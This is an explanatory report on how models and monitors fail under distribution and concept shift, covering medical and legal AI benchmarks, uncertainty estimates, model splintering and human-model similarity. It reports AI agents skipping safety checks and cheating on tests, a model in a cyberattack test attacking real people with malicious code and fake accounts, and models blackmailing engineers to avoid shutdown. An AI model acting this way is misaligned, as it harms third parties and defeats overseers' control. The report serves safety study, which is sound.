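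Most of these environments, though, test for lost skill rather than a wrong goal. At deployment, the CoinRun levels in the benchmark become harder, the mazes become larger, and the robot arm meets unfamiliar shapes and colours. The simulated handover has the same bias because it uses an agent with less training as a stand-in for the novice. A less skilled agent may be uncertain where a capable one with the wrong goal would not be, so a threshold that works well for the less skilled agent could let the capable one run past the coin without a handover.

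## Language models given altered moral and medical cases

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Famous riddles, ethical dilemmas and exam questions appear there many times, usually followed by the same answer. Changing one decisive fact in such a case may reverse the right answer while leaving nearly all the wording the same. A model that relies on the wording will still give the familiar answer, even if the change has made it wrong.

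In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested several commercial language models on altered moral and medical cases. One was based on a 1970s riddle in which a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people fail to consider. The researchers changed the riddle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

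Another case was a standard dilemma in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

Local generalization assumes that the right action in one situation is also right in similar ones. These altered cases break that assumption if similarity is measured by wording. The two versions of the transfusion case may differ by a single sentence, and that sentence determines whether the doctors have a dispute with the parents at all.

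The colour classifier may have lost the white cat's shape, but a language model given the altered riddle receives the changed fact in plain words and could presumably repeat it if asked. The fact is therefore probably represented in the model but has too little influence on the answer. Wrong answers alone can't confirm this, because a model that had lost the fact could give the same answers.

Language models can also make the opposite error by reacting to changes that don't matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) made small changes to the labels in prompts about moral dilemmas. Even very subtle ones could alter which values a model appeared to hold.

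### Exam questions without the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam collection by replacing the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes one question about a newborn with an inward-turning foot. This condition usually resolves by itself, so the right answer was to reassure the parents. In the altered version, the model had to reject every treatment on the list.

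The researchers started with 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. They gave both versions of each question to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
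| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

One of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost 26 points, another lost 34 and the third lost 37. The paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models match familiar patterns, since the patient and the right treatment stay the same. Alternatively, the models may have learned to avoid the new option. If "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in ordinary exams, a model could identify the right treatment, fail to find it in the list, and choose the closest alternative. Students might do the same, but the researchers did not test people. Under either explanation, the model answers wrongly because it follows a regularity that no longer holds.

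DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only models trained specifically to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. Because there were only 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 points.

### How engineers measure a language model's uncertainty

Bedi and colleagues measured only accuracy. Whether a monitor could have caught the wrong answers depends on how uncertain the models were, which engineers commonly estimate in four ways.

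A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities, as a classifier does for its classes. The probability of an answer made of tokens t₁ to t_n is

P(answer | question) = Π_i p(t_i | question, t₁, …, t_{i−1})

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to get lower values, and engineers often average the logarithms instead. Token probability also depends on wording, so "The surgeon is his mother" and "It's his mum" each get only part of the probability even though they have the same meaning. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it usually gives its final answer a probability near 1, even if the reasoning went wrong in the first line.

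Engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. But the model produces this number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may reflect how confidently people usually write about such questions.

A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compute the share of answers that match the most common one. This works well for multiple-choice questions. For free text, engineers can group the answers by meaning, then apply the earlier entropy formula to the groups' shares. Researchers call the result semantic entropy. Ten differently worded answers that all name the mother have a semantic entropy of 0. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log 10, or about 2.3.

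None of the four methods checks the answer against the facts of the case. Suppose a model answers the altered riddle with "mother" eight times and "father" twice. Suppose it also answers a hard but ordinary question correctly six times out of ten, and gives each of two wrong answers twice. The semantic entropy is 0.50 for the riddle and 0.95 for the ordinary question. Any threshold that accepts the ordinary question also accepts the riddle, although "mother" is wrong.

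A calculation shows when a changed fact would make the model uncertain. Suppose the model chooses between "mother" and "father", and the familiar wording makes the logit for "mother" 8 higher than the logit for "father". The changed fact reduces this difference by b.

| Effect of the changed fact, b | Probability of "mother" | Chance that ten answers all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |
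| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.975 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 0.0025 | 0.975 |

The model is uncertain only when the altered fact and the familiar wording influence its answer about equally. It confidently gives the right answer when the fact has a large effect and the wrong one when the fact has little effect. In the latter case, ten repetitions will probably all agree. Repeated answers come from the same weights, so they resemble an ensemble whose members all learned the colour rule.

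### Confidence when a fact rules out the usual answer

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) measured confidence on cases of this kind. They wrote 100 new multiple-choice questions designed to suggest a familiar answer that the details of the case rule out. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that medical texts often mention alongside brain bleeds. But this patient was born without a brain, so cannot have one. Other questions give a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment, then explain why that threshold does not apply to the patient. About half the questions include the option to seek more information.

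Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

Psychologists call this kind of fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect, and people show it too. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians chose a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are unlikely in practice. They also note that expert review of the questions does not establish that fixation caused the errors, which could instead have come from missing knowledge, for example.

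They measured confidence by asking each question 15 times and computing how well the answers agreed. They chose agreement because earlier medical research had found it more informative than token probability or stated confidence. For each repetition, they changed the patient's age by up to ten days, which varied the input slightly without affecting the medical answer, since none of the patients were infants.

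They compared the models' confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two:

Brier score = average of (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A model that gives the same answer in every repetition and is right on 52% of the questions scores 0.48. If its confidence were 0.52 on every question, it would score about 0.25. All the leading models were overconfident. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones, which were less accurate but even more overconfident.

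The models often repeated wrong answers, but these results don't show how many of the errors a confidence threshold would have caught, because an overconfident model can still be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The questions were also new, so there were no original versions to compare them with. A direct test would give a model the ordinary and altered versions of the same case and check whether its confidence falls when the decisive fact changes.

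On the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right at least 11 times out of 15 on nine, 5 to 10 times on three, and at most 4 times on eight. Kim and colleagues call these last eight questions "confidently incorrect". The label requires knowing the right answer, so an operator who had only the model's answers could not apply it. It also doesn't always separate confident error from doubt, because it would fit a model that spread its 15 answers over several wrong options.

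Another kind of test, the script concordance test, gives the examinee a short medical case and then adds new information. Language models often did worse than senior residents on these tests because they were overconfident, according to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

The models that Bedi and Kim tested are about two years old, so their error rates should not be applied to current models. Newer models answer almost every question correctly on unaltered exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. These scores do not guarantee high scores on altered questions, since o3-mini fell from 96% to 79% when its questions were altered.

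Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as strong on specialist exam questions but weaker in complex medical reasoning. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) classifies the errors a model can make when a detail contradicts the first impression. In its example, a patient with a history of epilepsy collapses, and a heart recording shows that the electrical signal between the heart's chambers is completely blocked. A model that anchors on the history would diagnose a seizure and overlook the heart problem.

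*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence about 2026 models outside medicine. It tested agents that keep notes between sessions. In the first session, a user asked the agent to do a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and told it to stop asking for confirmation. In a later session, the agent was given a much higher-stakes task, such as making a large payment. Each task contained a problem that the agent could find by checking, or a reason to ask the user first.

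Without memory of the first session, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The agents had applied a permission from a case where it was harmless to one where it could do harm.

The notes caused part of the problem by leaving out the circumstances. One of Sonnet 4.6's notes recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions and ended, "Just proceed." It omitted the decisive fact that the permission concerned a small chore, so the agent did not have that fact later. But when the agents received the full transcript of the first session instead, which included this fact, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs.

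Newer models did not always do better. In another experiment, agents took notes while repairing outdated software tests, then faced tests they could pass only by violating the specification. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% of runs but barely affected Fable 5's.

### When the model is told that the target is real

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected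 real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

A person would care a great deal whether the maintainer is part of the exercise or a stranger. AISI replayed the scenario in simulation and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the technical report on the same investigation, reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

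Asking the model directly is somewhat like retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with bird photographs. It shows that the model can make the relevant judgement from the information it has, even though it doesn't act on that judgement. The comparison is not exact, because the question itself may prompt the model to consider something it would otherwise leave out. The investigation examined behaviour and written reasoning, so it provides no evidence about whether an uncertainty score would have changed.

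Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. This was true in the replays, so their results should be interpreted cautiously. A model that had seen many simulated networks in training and testing might reasonably doubt a statement that this one was real. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

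In a wider review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Clearer evidence about the setting might help a model that misjudges where it is, but would do little for one that is willing to cause harm.

### How far alignment training carries over

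Developers use alignment training to make a model act as they intend, even in situations they did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this training works on older Claude models. An earlier study had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, where some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas improved its behaviour in the test but not in separate audits that used other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training.

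Kutasov and colleagues also tried training data that looked much less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better in the separate audits. The researchers suggest that the advice taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas by more than a factor of three.

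Test results can therefore be misleading when the test cases resemble the training cases. If a model learns to recognise the style of a fictional dilemma, it will do well on every test in that style but may still show its old behaviour on an altered case in another style. The advice data make it less likely that the model learned only the style, because it had to apply what it learned to a different role.

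The problem remained seven months later, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that two models can also come out of identical alignment training with different values. Before that training, they gave each model synthetic documents that discussed a different specification of how it should behave. The alignment training examples evidently fit both sets of values, much as the original CoinRun levels fit both reaching the coin and running to the right. To find out which values a model had adopted, a developer would need cases in which the two sets require different answers.

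## Changes that the input does not show or that people have not yet judged

The altered riddle contained the fact that changes the answer, so a better model could use it. Sometimes the decisive fact is not in the input. For example, a patient may let a hospital share her scans with researchers and later withdraw her consent. The hospital should then stop sharing the scans, but they look the same as before, so no representation of them, however detailed, can show that she withdrew consent. In other cases, the input contains everything relevant, but people have not yet decided what they think about it.

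Concept shift, in which the labels change but the inputs do not, is also called real drift, as in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) attributes real drift to a change in the "hidden context", the circumstances that affect the label but are not part of the input.

### Why the alarm rate stays the same

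Suppose the inputs have the same distribution P before and after the change, and let A be the set of inputs on which a detector raises an alarm. Alarms before the change are false and alarms after it are true, so

false alarm rate = P(A) = true alarm rate

If individual inputs have the same distribution as before, the distance in the total variation bound is zero, so the AUROC is 0.5, even if the detector also uses the model's representation, answer or confidence. Collecting inputs for a month does not help either if whole months of inputs also have the same distribution as before.

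Gradual changes can be an exception. If two classes slowly trade places, the inputs have the same distribution at the start and at the end but not in between. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes that a monitor following the inputs throughout may be able to trace the change without labels.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) checked the equality on 1.37 million loans. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. Four monitors then compared each later year with 2008, using the borrowers' features and the model's scores, entropy and confidence. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward. The reversals did not change any monitor's readings.

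None of the monitors used the outcomes, so this result was certain in advance. Even without any reversals, real changes among borrowers pushed all four monitors over their thresholds from 2012 onwards, so an operator would have seen the highest level of alarm whether or not the outcomes had changed.

Lenders may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Even where people can check some cases sooner, the inputs cannot help them detect a change faster if only the labelling rule has changed. Cao (2026) proves in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that the same lower limit on the delay then applies whether or not a monitor uses the inputs. If people check one case in 100 and the rule changes just after a check, 99 cases go unchecked before the next check.

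### A new cutoff for blood pressure

In 2017, two American heart associations lowered the cutoff for hypertension (high blood pressure) from 140/90 to 130/80, as Al Kibria (2019) describes in *Racial/ethnic disparities in prevalence, treatment, and control of hypertension among US adults*. A reading of 135/85 counts as hypertension only under the new definition. *Estimated Change in Prevalence of Hypertension in Nepal* applied both definitions to the same survey of 13,519 people.

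Suppose a clinic examines these people with a model that reproduces the old definition perfectly and a detector that flags the most unusual or doubtful 5% of cases.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 2,869 | 5,977 |
| Wrong answers from the model | 0 | 3,108 |
| People the detector flags | 676 | 676 |

The share of wrong answers rises from zero to 23%, and the detector flags the same 676 people as before. Some of them may be among the 3,108 who now get wrong answers, especially if the model is least confident near the old cutoff, but the detector would catch at most 22% of the errors. The clinic would have no reason to suspect a change, because it got the same alarms when every answer was right.

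How much the new definition matters depends on how the clinic uses the model's output. According to figures in *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, the new definition raised the share of surveyed American adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%, but the share whom doctors should advise to take medication rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%. A change in how the clinic uses the output can therefore itself be a shift. If a clinic began to treat "hypertension" as advice to prescribe drugs, it would give the wrong advice to at least 9.4% of adults, even if its model followed the new definition perfectly.

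Updating the model once is not enough, because the guidelines changed again in 2025. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026) describes a different risk calculator, a lower treatment target and broader advice to treat people at low risk.

### The same facts under another law

A Thai inheritance case shows a similar reversal in law. A woman with social insurance died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. In 2014, the Supreme Court refused the claim because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave a language model the facts with each version of the statute. The model answered "no" with the old text, as the court had, and "yes" with the new one.

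Such changes are common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since been amended or repealed. But an amendment does not always change the answer. They tested 13 models on 759 cases with amended law. When the models read today's text instead of the text in force at the time, their scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 on the 428 cases in which the rule had changed, but did not fall on the 331 in which only the wording had changed. A monitor that raised an alarm at every amendment would have raised a false alarm in about 44% of these cases.

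One remedy is to add the missing information to the input. For a legal question, the input would include the date as well as the text. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force when the events occurred generally applies, though newer law sometimes governs earlier events.

A model can fail to use new information even when it is in the input. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions of medical guidelines and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the text of the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its advice. Incomplete advice can still be correct, and 91.6% of this model's answers were clinically correct. Two clinicians assessed 300 responses and found 144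 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect.

A model that isn't given the new text has only what it learned in training. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on 512 medical questions where the consensus had changed, and all eight relied on outdated knowledge.

### Concepts that come apart

In the cases above, someone had already decided what the right answer was after the shift. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the CoinRun replication described earlier, has studied what happens when nobody has decided. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he defines model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts that someone has built a goal on break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation.

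Sometimes it is obvious how to extend a concept to a new case, such as a car in a new colour, which is still a car. But a concept can also split into several. People once had a single idea of heat, which has since divided into temperature as physicists define it and the feeling of being hot or cold.

Armstrong also gives a formal version. A model of the world consists of features, the environments in which it is valid, and probabilities that link the features. A refined model has more features or better predictions, and a map q turns each detailed description e back into the old, coarser one. If R was the reward in the old model, a reward R* in the new model is a candidate to replace it when

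R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation that the old model covered. Many rewards can pass this test. Suppose the old model has only the categories "cat" and "dog", with a reward of 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and the refined model describes colour and shape separately. One family of candidates is

R* = w · (1 if white) + (1 − w) · (1 if dog-shaped)

A white dog scores 1 and a black cat scores 0 whatever the value of w, but a white cat scores w, so the old examples do not determine its reward. The reward has splintered if natural candidates for it disagree about situations that can now arise. Splintering is a matter of degree, because what counts as natural and how much disagreement matters are partly choices.

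People would choose w = 0 for the white cat without hesitation. Armstrong imagines a harder case, in which an AI chief executive is trained to maximise a company's share value, using examples of good and bad decisions and their effects on the share price. Rather than hack the stock ticker, the AI has the company develop semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' annual meeting. As the AI planned all along, the public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen to them sympathetically and manage their online accounts.

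In training, shareholders benefited when the share price rose, but now the price is zero and the owners have gained something else. People can at least try to compare the bears' value with the money lost, but deciding whether it was right to make the bears is a different kind of problem. Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly disastrous, and expects most readers to want more information, such as whether the bears can suffer.

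### Preferences that people have not stated or do not have

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but did not express in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined. The white cat is an example of the first kind, because anyone who labelled the photographs could have said what to do with it. The shareholders could probably also say whether they would trade their shares for a bear. In such cases, the system should ask, because more feedback resolves the question.

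People who have no preference yet can still give an answer, but it may depend on how they heard about the case or which comparison came to mind first. Someone who thinks of pets may accept the bears, while someone who thinks of servants may not. A label collected at that point records a first reaction, and a model trained on it would apply that reaction to every later case. To check whether people already have a preference, researchers could ask them the same question in several forms. Stable answers would suggest that they do.

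Armstrong suggests that a system should act more cautiously the more its reward has splintered. One cautious rule is to choose the plan whose worst score under any candidate reward is highest. Suppose, in made-up units, that the bears score −100 on share price and 140 on benefit to the owners, while an ordinary product scores 10 on both. The bears have the higher average, 20 against 10, but a system following the cautious rule would choose the ordinary product. The rule protects only against objections that some candidate reward reflects, so it does not protect the bears if no candidate counts their suffering.

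Armstrong is fairly hopeful that people can extend their values without disaster, as they did in going from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But Armstrong doesn't believe that human values have a single true essence, and thinks the difficulty of extending them is more a question for experiment than for theory. People's judgement may also become less reliable in unfamiliar situations, much as a classifier's does. Careful people can correct a bad first reaction by reasoning, but a persuasive, mistaken argument can also mislead them.

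### A classifier that never revises its model

Armstrong linked splintering to the general problem of inputs from outside the training distribution. A reader objected in the comments, giving the example of a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs. A white cat is outside its training distribution, but receiving one does not change the classifier's features or probabilities. On this view, an input can take a system outside its training distribution without causing splintering, which happens when a learning system revises its own model.

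Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. The reader answered that it matters for prevention, because developers can reduce the first risk by controlling the environment or detecting that it has changed, and the second by limiting how the system revises its features. The two agreed that the remedies after a failure may be similar. Armstrong was mainly interested in what an agent could do by itself once it suspected it was outside its distribution, and he saw detection as a matter of degree.

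The objection has force when a detector gives no warning. The agent must first suspect that something is wrong, but a colour classifier that never revises its model has no finer description in which "white" and "dog" could be separated, so it can't detect the splintering that people see.

A system that keeps more features has a better chance of noticing a change. In the interview, Armstrong describes a training set in which every image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. The label could depend on the upper digit, the lower digit or any single curve. If the system later sees many unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can infer that the upper and lower digits are separate features and ask which one determines the label. If only the law or a guideline has changed, the inputs will not show new combinations like this.

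### Whose judgement counts

A human-relevant shift changes what people would judge to be right. Because people disagree, the definition must specify the group or role whose judgment counts. Developers could ask the people a decision affects, defer to experts, follow the law or go by the majority. Their choice could affect, for example, whether an alarm goes off when a model keeps answering "no" to claims like the Thai sister's.

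| Whose judgement | When a monitor would flag the "no" | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | From the start, if it follows the sister; perhaps never, if it follows whoever would otherwise keep the money | Their interests conflict |
| Experts | When lawyers conclude that the amended text governs the claim | Experts may disagree |
| The law | When the amendment applies | An unfair rule raises no alarm until someone changes it |
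| The majority | When most people think that siblings should inherit, which may be before or after the amendment | A majority may overlook what matters to a few |

The law is often the easiest of these to apply because it is written down and dated, but it gives little guidance on the teddy bears before the government's ban. Experts could estimate whether the bears suffer, but their expertise would not settle how to weigh that suffering against the owners' benefit. If the bears are sentient, they are also affected parties who have not been consulted.

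Disagreement also limits what any model or monitor can achieve. If two groups want different answers for a share d of the inputs, a model that gives one answer per input is wrong by one group's standard on at least that share. *Status of Hypertension in Tehran* applied the older and newer American definitions to adults who took no medication for blood pressure. It found that 12.6% had hypertension by the older definition and 42.7% by the newer one. The newer cutoff is lower, so everyone who meets the older definition also meets the newer one, and d is the difference, 30.1%.

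A clinic that wanted an alarm whenever its model's answer was wrong under either definition would have to review at least 30% of these adults. If the clinic used only one definition, a perfect error monitor might raise no alarms, while a doctor who used the other definition would find almost a third of the answers wrong.

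## How human and model similarity are measured and compared

A detector that uses distances between representations can catch a human-relevant shift only if the model places inputs far apart when they differ in ways that matter to people. Researchers can check this before a failure occurs by asking people how similar various things are, computing how similar the model's representations of those things are, and comparing the results. They have also begun to retrain models to match people's similarity judgments more closely.

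### The odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, without being told which features to consider. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) uses THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects.

To find out which picture a model would choose, researchers compute the similarity of each pair of representations, often as a dot product:

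S_ij = x_i · x_j

The model's odd one out is the picture that does not belong to the most similar pair. Its odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which it matches the person's choice, and guessing gives one third. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, with a temperature T that sets how decisive the model is:

P(a is odd) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

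The table compares three networks that give colour and shape different strengths, with T = 1. The inputs are a white cat, a black cat and a white dog, with each feature coded as 1 or −1, as in the earlier example.

| | Colour 1, shape ½ | Colour ½, shape 1 | Colour 1, shape 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat and white dog | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| White cat and black cat | −0.75 | 0.75 | −1 |
| White dog and black cat | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1 |
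| Odd one out | Black cat (74%) | White dog (74%) | Black cat (79%) |

Most people would presumably pick the white dog. Halving the strength of colour and doubling that of shape turns the first network into the second and corrects its choice. Adjusting these strengths does not help the third network, because it does not represent shape. The first two networks are equally confident, so their confidence does not indicate that one of them chooses differently from people.

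People disagree with each other, which limits the accuracy any model can reach. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used an experiment in which 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. The majority choice of the other 29 matched a given person's choice 67.8% of the time. Useful scores on THINGS therefore range from about 33% to 67%.

### Comparing all the distances at once

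Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems arrange a whole set of objects. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, used it as follows:

1. Record the model's activations for each of n objects.
2. Compute a distance for every pair of objects, which is one minus the correlation between their activations.
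3. Compute the same distances for people, from brain recordings or from coordinates that a statistical model has fitted to their odd-one-out choices.
4. Rank the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs by distance in each system and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

If no two distances are equal, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means that both systems put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

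The three animals form three pairs. Suppose people find the two cats most alike, then the two white animals, then the white dog and the black cat. The first network in the table swaps the first two pairs, so the rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The network gets a fairly good correlation even though it picks the wrong odd one out. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form 1,717,731 pairs, so a single pair has almost no effect on ρ.

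### Learned distances and shared errors

Engineers who compress or generate images need a distance that reflects how different two pictures look. A widely used one from 2018 is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the activations of a trained network at several layers:

d(x, x′) = Σ_l average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l − a′_l)‖²

Here a_l and a′_l are the two pictures' activations at one position in layer l, scaled to length 1, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector w_l holds a weight for each channel, learned from people's choices about which of two distorted patches looks more like the original. LPIPS therefore suits differences such as blur and compression.

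DreamSim, from 2023, uses whole images. Its developers combined several pretrained networks into one representation f and fine-tuned it on people's choices about which of two generated images looked more like a third. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the representations:

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))

DreamSim can reflect layout and content better than LPIPS, but its training data also comes from people who judged how alike images looked, not whether the differences mattered.

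Error consistency uses answers instead of distances. It measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ made their mistakes independently, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong would be

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

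κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a model each label 90% of images correctly. The agreement expected by chance is then c_exp = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 82% of images, κ is 0, and if they are on 91%, κ is 0.5. A model can therefore be as accurate as a person and still fail on quite different images. A human reviewer could correct many of those failures, but only if a detector sent the images to the reviewer.

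*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared the errors that people and models make on distorted images. Some models matched people's errors well, but none nearly as well as people matched each other's. The paper argues that every score of human-model similarity needs this human baseline, because a model can't be expected to agree with people on images that people themselves disagree about.

### Retraining vision models on human judgements

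Ordinary training does little to make a model's similarities match people's. A network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes must keep the classes apart, but it isn't penalized for placing tabby cats nearer to raccoons than to other cats. In a 2024 preprint of the study on abstraction levels, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues report that ViT-L, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, matched 34.84% of the human choices in THINGS, barely better than guessing, while DINOv2 matched 51.24%.

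Their method for improving this, AligNet, has five steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the THINGS choices to estimate how likely people are to make each choice, so that an even split counts as doubt.
2. Take a large image model as a teacher and learn a transformation of its representations, x′ = Wx + b, that reproduces these probabilities. A penalty keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which preserves fine distinctions the teacher has already learned.
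3. Sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. Have the teacher assign probabilities to the three possible choices in each triplet.
5. Fine-tune other image models to give the same probabilities.

The second step raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. To test the fine-tuned models, the researchers collected a new set of human judgements called Levels. Its coarse triplets show three very different things, fine triplets show three things of the same kind, and class-boundary triplets show two things of one class and one of another. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among seven models.

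| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | 93.1% to 94.2% | 89.2% |

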